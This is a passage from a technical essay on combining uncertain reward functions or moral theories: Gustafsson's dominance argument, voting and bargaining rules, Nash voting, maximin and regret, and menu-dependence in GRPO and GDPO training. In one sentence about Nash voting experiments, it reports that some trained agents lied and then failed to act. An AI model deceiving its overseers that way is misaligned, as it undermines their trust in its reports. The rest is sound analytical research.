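| Supports theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Supports theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Supports theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Supports theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Each menu has two options on which the theories disagree, so every narrow normalisation follows the theory with more credence. The agent goes up whether the news supports theory 1 or theory 2.

Before the news arrives, the agent can evaluate the plan of always going up. If theory 1 is true, the news will support it with probability 0.6. (The agent gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to theory 1 being true and the news supporting it, and dividing by the 0.5 credence in theory 1 gives 0.6.) The plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to theory 1, and the same calculation gives 3.4 for theory 2. Always going down is worth 4 according to either theory.

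The agent can work out in advance that its plan is worse than the opposite plan whichever theory is correct. This conclusion doesn't require comparing a point under theory 1 with a point under theory 2. If the shift in credence is *e*, always going up is worth 3 + 4*e*, which is less than 4 when *e* is less than a quarter. The result also applies to following the most probable theory, choosing the option most likely to be right, and using the Borda count over the menu.

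Gustafsson gives a second case in which the news about ethics does not also determine which choice the agent faces, a feature of the first case that may seem contrived. After the news, an independent coin toss decides between two menus. On one, going up is worth 7 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2. On the other, these values are swapped. Going down is always worth 6 under both theories. An agent that follows the theory with more credence goes up when that theory values going up at 7, and goes down otherwise. With a shift of 0.1, its plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 according to each theory, while always going down is worth 6.

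### Replies to Gustafsson

The argument rests on three premises. The first is that when two theories disagree about two options and nothing connects their scales, the agent should follow the theory with more credence. The second, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that a choice should not depend on options the agent can no longer reach. The third is that an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

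One objection to the third premise is that it calculates expected value with the wrong probabilities. Before the news, the agent thinks the news is equally likely to support either theory, so perhaps each theory's calculation should use probabilities of a half instead of 0.6 and 0.4. But this would lower the value of always going up from 3.4 to 3, so it wouldn't rescue that plan. Gustafsson also shows that the change would count against maximising ordinary expected value, even when the theories share a unit. Suppose they do, and the news raises the favoured theory's credence to 0.75. Going up is worth 5 under the favoured theory and 1 under the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6 respectively. After the news, going up has an expected value of 4 and going down 3, so the agent should go up. With probabilities of a half, however, both theories would value always going up at 3 and always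 going down at 4. This calculation is wrong because it ignores that evidence tends to favour the true theory.

Another reply is that evaluating plans makes no sense when the agent has nothing to decide. Gustafsson answers by adding an earlier choice between two identical copies of the whole problem. The agent then has a decision to make at the start, and the plans that involve going up are still worse.

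Defenders of resolute choice reject the second premise. A resolute agent makes its plan at the start and keeps to it. A resolute agent that follows its favourite theory would never plan to go up in both cases, because theory 1 recommends going up only if the news supports theory 1, and theory 2 recommends the reverse. Gustafsson objects that such an agent ignores what it later learns about ethics, and that the starting point has no special status.

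A system that fixes only its scale in advance still responds to evidence, whereas a person who settles on one theory in advance can fairly be accused of ignoring it. The two theories have the same spread over all the plans available at the start, so a point counts equally under both. After the news raises credence in theory 1 to 0.6, going up has an expected gain of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the system goes down. If the news had raised that credence to 0.8, the expected gain would have been 0.8 and the expected loss 0.6, so the system would have gone up.

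Such a scale violates separability, and so does Ecoffet and Lehman's average over visited states. That average includes both menus, so it too makes the agent go down in this case. If we remove the choice that follows news for theory 2, the average covers only the other menu, and the agent goes up there. The agent's decision therefore depends on a menu it will not face after the news arrives.

The remaining possibility is to give up the first premise and adopt a fixed exchange rate between the theories. Gustafsson doubts that any such rate could avoid being arbitrary. Even if all theories used one universal scale of moral value, two versions of utilitarianism could differ only in that everything mattered twice as much on one of them. No argument for utilitarianism favours either version, so any way of dividing one's credence between them would also be arbitrary. He mentions that it may be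 irrational to have credence in more than one theory, but admits that this is little help to someone who does.

Yet an agent that maximises expected value with an arbitrary exchange rate meets both of the other premises, as long as the rate never changes, and Gustafsson concludes that this might still be the best approach. A broad scale with fixed prior weights has the same advantage, because its exchange rate is constant and doesn't depend on which options the agent can reach. His objection to old priors is therefore no stronger against such a scale than the charge of arbitrariness is against the approach he ends up recommending. Keeping the rate constant takes some care, since a system that recalculated its scale each time it was retrained could follow one of the plans that every theory ranks as worse.

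## Voting, bargaining and worst-case rules

A fixed exchange rate between candidate reward functions is arbitrary, and a calculated one depends on the options chosen for the calculation. Voting and bargaining rules try to avoid using an exchange rate. Worst-case rules instead drop the credences and use only a list of the reward functions that might be correct. Under most of these rules, adding an option can still change the choice, but which options have this effect depends on the rule.

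### Following a single theory

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the candidate with the highest credence. On the trolley grid, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in all-harm would switch whenever X is more than 1. While the credences stay fixed, the rule satisfies every version of independence. The usual complaint is that it ignores how much is at stake according to the other candidates. Gustafsson replies that this complaint depends on comparing stakes between theories, which the rule is meant to avoid.

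The rule's sensitivity to how we divide theories is harder to defend. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different actions. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. She doesn't know how much more it matters, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions that disagree in a few rare cases. In a choice between two distributions, all 98 favour the more equal one, but the rule tells her to follow utilitarianism because she has more credence in it than in any single version of prioritarianism.

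Gustafsson answers that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, which leads to cycles. The other is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case the rule can use a better way of counting theories. A designer would still have to write down that way of counting, which neither side has done.

Choosing the option most likely to be right is also menu-dependent. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge, Julia, who is confident the defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him.

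| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retry, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retry, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 0.31 | Acquit, retry, convict |

Under a rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, Julia should convict an innocent man, although every theory ranks a retrial first or second. If acquittal became impossible, she should order a retrial, because it would be best according to both common-sense morality and deontology, which have a combined credence of 0.65. Her decision therefore depends on whether acquittal is available, even though she would not choose it.

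### The Borda count for theories that only rank

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count when theories rank options but don't measure how far apart they are. With two points for first place and one for second, weighted by credence, a retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

Voting theorists often prefer rules based on head-to-head contests. If one option beats each of the others, these rules always pick it. If none does, the Simpson–Kramer method, a popular rule of this kind, picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. MacAskill and colleagues reject such rules because they can respond perversely to a change in credence. In their example, a commander choosing between four ways of getting aid through enemy territory hears a new argument for the last of five theories.

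| Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the argument, D's heaviest defeat is by 0.25, and every other option has a heavier one, so D wins. Afterwards, D loses to C by 0.40, while no option beats B by more than 0.10, so B wins. The theory that gained credence ranks D above B, so its gain led to an option it ranks lower. Under the Borda count, the same change moves the choice from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. Every rule that guarantees victory to an option that wins all its head-to-head contests has this fault in some cases. The usual reason for favouring such rules, that they are hard for dishonest voters to manipulate, does not apply here because a theory can't misreport its ranking.

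The Borda count does badly when theories provide more than a ranking. Suppose two equally probable theories score A, B and C at (10, 9, 0) and (0, 90, 100). B is close to the best option on both theories, but all three options tie under the Borda count, with an average of one point each. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use variance normalisation for theories with meaningful scores. When an agent has credence in both these theories and theories that only rank options, they tentatively suggest treating the Borda points from the latter as scores and giving them the same variance as the other theories' scores.

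Like variance normalisation, the Borda count is sensitive to copies: adding a duplicate of one option can change which option wins. Suppose Sophie can do nothing, divert a trolley with a switch or push a large man in front of it. Her credence is 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks switching first, pushing second and doing nothing last. The other 0.6 is split equally between two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One ranks switching above pushing, and the other rates the two as equally bad. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it. Weighted by credence, switching scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4, so switching wins. If the switch can go left or right, with the same result, each way of switching still scores 0.5, but doing nothing now scores 0.6 and wins. As with variance normalisation, making the two ways of switching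 share a single weight restores the original choice.

Withdrawing a losing option can also change the winner. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and tentatively prefer to count points using only the options currently available, because nobody knows where an option ranks among all conceivable ones. They doubt that cycles make an agent vulnerable to losing money, citing an argument that the agent could foresee the later trades and regulate its own choices. Gustafsson considers that argument rebutted, because an agent that reasons backwards from the last trade, even in a very limited way, can still lose money.

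### Choosing a theory at random

A system could instead draw a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and choose the option that theory ranks highest. This rule, random dictatorship, needs no common unit, and splitting a theory in two makes no difference. An option that no theory ranks first doesn't affect the probabilities of the others. Adding an option can lower the probabilities of existing ones but never raise them, so the rule meets a natural version of contraction consistency for random choice. It violates Luce's condition on ratios, since a new option may take probability from only one of two existing options, but this seems to count against the condition.

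One drawback is that the rule never compromises. If two theories score three options at (0, 99, 100) and (100, 99, 0), it never picks the second option, which is almost perfect according to both. Ecoffet and Lehman report that more elaborate random rules can avoid this fault, but they raise another objection to any random rule that gives theories influence in proportion to their credence. Suppose a "doomsday button" would shut down the internet for ever. Pressing it is extremely bad according to theories with 99.9% of the credence, but good according to a theory opposed to all technology, which has the remaining 0.1%. The system then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing the button each time it draws a theory. If it draws one at every time step, the chance that it has pressed the button after 1,000 steps is about 63%.

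Drawing a theory only once, before deployment, would reduce the risk. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every revision of the credences would seem to require a new draw. Even a single draw leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that a system does something nearly every theory regards as a disaster, when a safe alternative was available.

### Nash voting

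Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative to variance normalisation is strategic voting, in which a separate neural network votes on behalf of each candidate. All the networks receive the same budget for each episode. At every step, each network gives every action a number, positive to support it or negative to oppose it. The system multiplies each vote by the candidate's credence, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. It then deducts an amount for each vote from the network's budget. In the main experiments, this amount was the vote's size, ignoring the sign. If a network's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the system shrinks them to fit, and the network has no votes for the rest of the episode.

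Each network learns by trial and error to maximise its own candidate's return. The intended result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of voting strategies in which no network could do better by changing its votes while the others kept theirs. Each network faces the same costs regardless of the size of its candidate's rewards, so multiplying a reward function by ten does not change the equilibrium.

On the ordinary trolley grid, the agent followed the candidate with more credence. There is only one decision to influence, so both networks spend their full budgets on it. With a credence of 0.4 in all-harm, switching gets at most 0.4 of a full budget's support against 0.6 for doing nothing, whether two or ten people are on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. When an episode contained two trolleys in succession, with one budget for both and an unknown number of people on the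 second track, the networks could benefit from saving votes. The agent then responded somewhat to the number of people on the first track.

A "double" trolley grid tested whether the agent would compromise. It could do nothing, push a large man on to the track to stop the trolley, or divert the trolley towards two people instead of one.

| Candidate | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
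| All-harm | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Caused-harm | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is 5, the two candidates' scores have the same variance, and maximising their weighted sum favours switching at any credence in all-harm between 0.25 and 0.75. Nash voting never chose to switch, apart from minor artefacts. The network with more credence could outvote any support for the compromise and get its own preferred option.

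Ecoffet and Lehman then made the opponent unpredictable. During training, each network represented a randomly chosen candidate, which could be all-harm, caused-harm or an invented candidate with different scores for pushing and switching. In the test, all-harm again faced caused-harm, and the agent sometimes switched. This supports their explanation that the failure to compromise comes partly from tactical voting against a known opponent.

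The evidence is weaker than for variance normalisation, because training often failed to settle. When a run was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman picked by eye the plot that seemed to best represent the equilibrium, instead of using the last one. With two double trolleys in succession, training was so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed. Charging the square of each vote, which voting theorists generally prefer, made the results even less stable. On the grid with the guard, it produced agents that lied and then didn't push.

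Nash voting passed the doomsday test, since a network gains nothing by casting votes against an option that no other network supports. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proving either claim, that the rule is independent of irrelevant alternatives in general and that it violates the Pareto condition, because competing networks can reach outcomes that are worse for all of them.

A network might steer the agent into situations where a rival network has to use many of its votes to prevent something terrible, leaving the rival without votes later. If that can happen, an option the agent never takes could still change its later choices, because the rival used up its votes blocking that option.

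### From free votes to variance

Stakes insensitivity and the lack of compromise both come from votes that misrepresent what a candidate values. Ecoffet and Lehman show that if votes have to be honest, Nash voting turns into variance normalisation. An honest vote must be a rescaled version of the candidate's scores:

vote for action *a* in state *s* = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *β*(*s*)) / *α*.

The network can set only *β* and *α*. The proof assumes that the sequence of states is fixed and that each vote uses an amount of the budget equal to its square. The budget is *n* × *k* for an episode of *n* steps with *k* actions each.

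1. Subtracting *β*(*s*) from every score doesn't affect which action wins, so the network should choose it to make the votes as cheap as possible. The sum of squares is smallest when *β*(*s*) is the mean score in that state.
2. A smaller *α* makes the votes larger, so the network should reduce *α* until it has spent the whole budget.
3. At that point *α*² equals the average, over the states in the episode, of the variance of the scores, so each candidate's votes are its centred scores divided by the square root of that average.

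With five people on the track, all-harm scores switching at −1, doing nothing at −5 and doomsday at −300. Its honest votes are 0.72, 0.69 and −1.41, which use 0.52, 0.48 and 2.00 of a budget of 3. Opposing doomsday takes two thirds of the budget, and the votes for switching and doing nothing differ by only 0.03. A network that could vote freely would use its whole budget to separate those two options.

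The derivation is a further argument for variance only if a vote's cost should be the square of its size. If the cost is the size itself, as in the main experiments, the *β* with the lowest cost is the median, and the same steps lead to dividing the scores by their average absolute distance from the median. The cost function plays the same role here as the measure of distance in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' first argument.

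The cost rule also affects whether splitting a theory into versions can change the result. Suppose the designer scales each candidate's budget by its credence, instead of scaling its votes. With squared costs and positive votes only, a credence of 0.6 in all-harm allows a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, for switching, and a credence of 0.4 in caused-harm allows 0.63 for doing nothing, so switching wins. If the designer then splits caused-harm into two versions, each with a credence of 0.2, each can cast a vote of √0.2. Their votes total 0.89, so doing nothing wins, even though both versions recommend the same action as before. Ecoffet and Lehman scale the votes to avoid this, since two votes weighted by 0.2 add up to one weighted by 0.4.

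### Bargaining over policies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral theories like delegates to a parliament, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make one version of this idea precise. They use Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the option or lottery with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. To take account of credences, they raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence:

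(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

Here *u* is a theory's score for the option, *d* is its score at the disagreement point and *p* is its credence. Changing a theory's unit or zero point does not change the choice. Nor does dividing a theory in two, because the two exponents add up to *p*.

The rule is good at finding compromises. If two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and disagreement would give both theories zero, it selects the middle option at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. If there are only two options, the theories disagree about which is better, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the rule gives a lottery in which each theory's preferred option has a probability equal to the credence in that theory. On the ordinary trolley grid, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in all-harm would switch with a probability of 0.6, as under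 random dictatorship.

The doomsday button is therefore a problem for bargaining as well. Suppose the disagreement point is again each theory's worst score, and the anti-technology theory gives every option except the button the same score. If the system never presses the button, that theory's gain is zero, and so is the whole product. The product is largest when the probability of pressing the button is 0.1%, the theory's credence.

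Nash's solution also gives an odd result when someone must divide a donation between poverty relief and animal welfare. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money spent on it, the solution can recommend splitting the money, which many people find attractive. But it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split donations would accept the coin toss.

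#### The disagreement point

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what happens if they fail to agree. There is no such fact for theories, so the designer has to choose a disagreement point, and this choice affects each theory's share. Suppose two equally probable theories can divide one unit of value between them. If both would get zero without an agreement, each gets 0.5 by bargaining. If the first would get 0.4 and the second zero, the first gets 0.7 by bargaining, because it has less to lose from disagreement.

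Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider setting the disagreement point at each theory's worst score, the expected result of a random dictatorship, or an outside standard such as doing nothing. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and lets the representatives trade. A natural disagreement point is then what each representative could achieve alone with its share, at least for decisions about resources that can be divided.

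Nash's solution satisfies the bargaining version of independence only while the disagreement point stays fixed. Computing the disagreement point from the menu can reintroduce menu-dependence. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do. The last application proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals to study migraine. The two right-hand columns show the plain product of gains, using each theory's worst available score as the disagreement point. They assume equal credences, so the plain product gives the same ranking as the weighted one.

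| Application | All species | Humans only | Product without rat study | Product with rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the rat study, the grant goes to disease eradication. Adding the rat study lowers the first theory's worst score from 10 to −50. The grant then goes to cash transfers, because the 5 points that disease eradication adds under that theory are small compared with a possible loss of 60.

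Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would prevent this by excluding an option from the calculation of the disagreement point if another option is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This excludes the rat study, because cash transfers are better on both theories. The remedy has the same weakness as deleting doomsday from the trolley grid, since adding a third theory that favoured the rat study, however improbable, would put the study back into the calculation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that a normalisation rule can restrict its calculation to the same options, so bargaining has no advantage here.

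#### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining solution that gives every side the same fraction of its greatest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. If a system must pick a single policy without lotteries, the nearest equivalent is to maximise the smallest fraction. The table shows the gains of two equally probable candidates over a fixed disagreement point, before and after policy E becomes available.

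| Policy | Gain, candidate 1 | Gain, candidate 2 | Product | Smallest fraction, without E | Smallest fraction, with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 14 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Nash's rule picks A with or without E. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks A without E, but adding E raises candidate 1's greatest possible gain from 10 to 14. A then gives candidate 1 a smaller fraction of that gain, so the system switches to B. Terrible options like doomsday don't affect this rule if the disagreement point is fixed.

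Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention Luce and Raiffa's defence of such behaviour, which is that a player may aspire to more when the best available outcome improves. This makes some sense for a person, who may feel entitled to more on seeing what is possible. But a reward function gives E the same score whether or not E is available, so it is hard to see what aspiring to more would mean for it.

#### One decision or several

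Nash's solution also depends on whether the system considers decisions separately or together. Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Options | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
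| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers the decisions one at a time, the theories directly disagree about each, so Nash's solution is to toss a coin for each. The two coin tosses are worth 0 on average according to both theories. If she considers the decisions together, Nash's solution is to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 according to both theories.

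Trades between theories are possible only when the bargaining covers all decisions at once, just as stakes affected Nash voting only when one budget had to cover two trolleys. A designer can allow such trades by treating whole policies as the options, but the calculation is then far larger. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a problem, because in practice people have to consider decisions in small groups. A fixed weighted sum gives the same answer whether decisions are considered together or separately, provided the value of one doesn't depend on another.

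Their 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of maximising expected value. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question whether bargaining or normalised expected value is better.

### Ranking policies by volume

Voting rules that count positions in a ranking are impractical for policies, because there are far too many policies to rank. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses volume instead. It represents each policy by how often the system takes each action in each state when following that policy, which makes the policy a point in a many-sided solid. A policy's rank under a reward function is the fraction of the solid's volume occupied by policies that are worse under that function. Multiplying a reward function by ten or adding a constant doesn't change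 which policies are worse, so the reward functions don't need a common unit.

Alamdari and colleagues adapted several rules from social choice theory to handle disagreement between people. The Borda count adds up the ranks people give a policy. The proportional veto core lets 60% of the people block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% or so of the policies to it. Quantile fairness aims for a policy that everyone ranks highly. The Borda count was hard to compute, though practical with standard optimisation software. Quantile fairness had an efficient algorithm and did especially well in their experiments on fairness.

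But volume depends on what the system can do, so adding an option can change the ranks. On a trolley grid with one decision and five people on the track, a policy is a probability for each option. With only switching and doing nothing available, and a credence of 0.6 in all-harm, the Borda count by volume recommends always switching. Adding the doomsday option turns the line of possible policies into a triangle, and most of the policies in it have a substantial chance of doomsday. All-harm ranks nearly all of these below doing nothing, so its rank for always doing nothing rises from zero to 0.987. The recommended policy is then to do nothing with a probability of 83%. With equal weights, adding doomsday would raise the probability under quantile fairness from 50% to 73%.

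The volume method therefore removes the arbitrary unit, but irrelevant options still affect the result. Later work on disagreement between people has also combined reward models without merging them. In a 2025 set of eight models, the split between two answers matches the split in human votes.

### Maximin

A system that has no credences, or none reliable enough to use, can use a worst-case rule such as maximin. Maximin finds each option's lowest score under any reward function that might be correct, and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. With five people on the track, the lowest score for switching is −1 and the lowest for doing nothing is −5, so the system switches.

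An option's lowest score doesn't depend on the other options on the menu. Maximin therefore satisfies contraction consistency and is unaffected by doomsday, as long as the scores themselves stay fixed. But it requires both a common unit and a common zero point. If we multiply the caused-harm scores by ten, the lowest score for switching becomes −10 and the agent does nothing. If we instead add 10 to every all-harm score, which leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, the lowest scores are −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent again does nothing. Adding this constant would not change which option has the highest weighted average.

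Maximin also gives a reward function with a credence of one in a billion as much influence as any other. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) compared maximin with several less extreme rules, including a weighted sum, the median and a product of rewards, for combining twelve reward models to train a small language model. The differences in results were indistinguishable from noise. This is some evidence that the choice of rule can matter little. However, the reward models represented principles such as relevance and factuality, some of which were strongly correlated, and rules differ most when the reward functions conflict. Williams describes the product as independent of scale and of irrelevant alternatives, but, as with Nash's solution, this holds only for rewards measured from a fixed zero point.

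### A baseline for the cautious robot

The robot that avoided lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid world used a form of maximin. It sampled reward functions that fitted the engineer's instructions and looked for the route with the best worst-case reward. Maximising expected reward would have discarded the information about uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average of the reward functions.

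They noticed the problem of the zero point while designing this planner. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and we shift the features of the terrain so that the second action has a value of zero under every reward function. Unless every reward function in the sample prefers the first action, its worst case is negative, so the robot takes the second. Shifting the features the other way would favour the first action just as strongly. Rewards need a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

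- The starting position has a value of zero under every reward function. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- The average behaviour from the training environment, which had no lava, has a value of zero, so an unsure robot tries to act as it did there.
- Each reward function has its own zero, based on all the routes available. It is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over those routes, which roughly controls for how much reward there is to be had.

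The second baseline worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because the new environment resembled the old one, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A new route leaves the first two baselines unchanged but adds a term to the sum in the third. If one reward function rates the new route very highly, that function's scores for every other route fall, and it is more likely to determine the worst case even if the robot never takes the new route.

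In the same comparison, the robot was substantially more reliable when it took the worst reward function separately for each step than when it used one for the whole route. With one function for the whole route, the route looks as bad as it might be only if a single function in the sample gives low rewards to every dangerous kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step method can use a different function for each kind. The robot then prepares for a combination of rewards that may not fit any single candidate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such caution would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

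A milder form of caution subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) got the best results of the methods it tried by subtracting the variance of the reward across the possible reward functions. But while the agent was still very unsure, it took very safe routes with much smaller rewards. How cautious an agent with this penalty is also depends on the unit of reward, even when all the reward functions use the same unit. Suppose a risky route has an expected reward of 5 and a variance of 4, and a safe route has a certain reward of 2. The risky route scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the safe route scores 2, so the agent takes the safe one. If we divide all rewards by ten, the risky route scores 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46 and the safe route scores 0.2, so it takes the risky one.

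### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a reward function is the gap between its score and the best score available under that function, so the best score serves as the reference point. The minimax-regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Adding 10 to every all-harm score now makes no difference, because the best score also rises by 10. Changing a function's unit can still change the choice. With five people on the track, the largest regret is 1 for switching and 4 for doing nothing, so the rule chooses switching. Multiplying caused-harm scores by ten raises the largest regret for switching to 10, so the rule chooses doing nothing.

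Adding an attractive option can change the rule's choice, but adding doomsday can't, because it is not the best option under either candidate. For example, Alice's assistant might be choosing between two flights, unsure whether she cares mostly about time or money. As before, one reward function subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. Then a third flight appears, which takes half an hour and costs $8.

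| Flight | Score if time matters most | Score if money matters most | Largest regret, two flights | Largest regret, three flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2, five hours | −47 | −23 | 23 | 34.5 |
| $6, two hours | −24 | −56 | 33 | 33 |
| $8, half an hour | −12.5 | −72.5 | – | 49.5 |

With two flights, the assistant books the five-hour one. Adding the new flight raises the best score under the first function from −24 to −12.5, which adds 11.5 to the regret of the five-hour flight. The largest regret of the two-hour flight stays at 33, because that regret comes from the other function. The assistant now books the two-hour flight, although it has learned nothing about Alice and doesn't book the new flight. Maximin would book the five-hour flight with or without the new flight.

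The rule thus violates contraction consistency, and someone who controls the menu can exploit this by adding an offer that the assistant will turn down. Measuring regret against a fixed list of flights would prevent the reversal, but flights that Alice can't book would then affect the choice between those she can.

Regret is easier to defend as a guide to asking questions. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier apply minimax regret to planning when the system knows only bounds on the rewards. The chosen plan's maximum regret is the most the system could lose by not knowing the true reward function. The system can look for questions that would reduce this figure and stop asking when it is small enough.

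For that purpose, it makes sense for the figure to respond to a new option. Alice's assistant has more to lose by guessing wrong when the half-hour flight appears, since the smallest achievable maximum regret rises from 23 to 33. That increase is a good reason to ask her whether she cares more about time or money, but it does little to justify booking the two-hour flight without asking.

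## Menu-dependence in the training of language models

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, developers commonly have it write several answers to each prompt and then compare them. The sampled answers act as a menu, though the comparison determines which kinds of answer the model will give more often, rather than which one it picks. Developers also sample answers for people to compare when training a reward model. In both cases, adding a poor answer can change how two better ones compare.

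### Several rewards and one group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used method of this kind. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer may earn several rewards, such as one for being correct and one for following the required format. Developers usually add these up first. If answer *j* earns rewards *r*₁(*j*), *r*₂(*j*) and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, then

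*R*(*j*) = *w*₁ × *r*₁(*j*) + *w*₂ × *r*₂(*j*) + …

advantage of *j* = (*R*(*j*) − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, object that this throws information away. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two pass-or-fail rewards. If the better answer passes one more test than the other, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. If it passes two more, they are exactly the same. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding:

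*A*ᵢ(*j*) = (*r*ᵢ(*j*) − mean of *r*ᵢ) / (standard deviation of *r*ᵢ)

advantage of *j* = *w*₁ × *A*₁(*j*) + *w*₂ × *A*₂(*j*) + …

If one response passes two more tests than the other, their advantages are now 1.41 and −1.41. A last step takes the advantages across the whole training batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The advantages in every group already average zero, so this step only divides them all by the same number.

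Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove a related result for continuous scores. With the other answers held fixed, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends on its rewards only through their sum. They regard this as a defect. But if the weights are right, two answers with the same weighted sum are equally good and should get the same advantage. The objection is stronger when nobody knows the right weights.

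GDPO's first step is variance normalisation over a small menu, the group of answers. The rewards correspond to the candidate reward functions and the weights to the credences. The formula is the same, although a developer wants correctness and good format at once, whereas rival candidates can't all be correct. GRPO divides every answer's total by the same number, so another answer in the group can never reverse the order of two others. But it requires the rewards to share a unit. GDPO removes that requirement and becomes menu-dependent.

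An example shows the reversal. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1. Suppose answer *a* scores (1, 0) on correctness and format, and answer *b* scores (0, 1). The weights are 1.2 for correctness and 1 for format. A third answer, *c*, scores (−3, 0), which is worse than both on correctness and no better than either on format.

| Answer | GRPO, *a* and *b* only | GRPO, with *c* | GDPO, *a* and *b* only | GDPO, with *c* |
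|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| *b* | −0.71 | 0.54 | −0.14 | 1.54 |
| *c* | – | −1.15 | – | −1.92 |

With only two answers, both methods give *a* the higher advantage. Adding *c* raises the standard deviation of correctness from 0.71 to 2.08 and lowers that of format from 0.71 to 0.58. Under GDPO, a point of correctness then counts a third as much as a point of format, down from 1.2 times as much, and *b*'s advantage is four times *a*'s. If *c* were well formatted and scored (−3, 1), GDPO would give *a* an advantage of −0.19, and training would make *a* less likely even though it has the highest weighted sum of the three.

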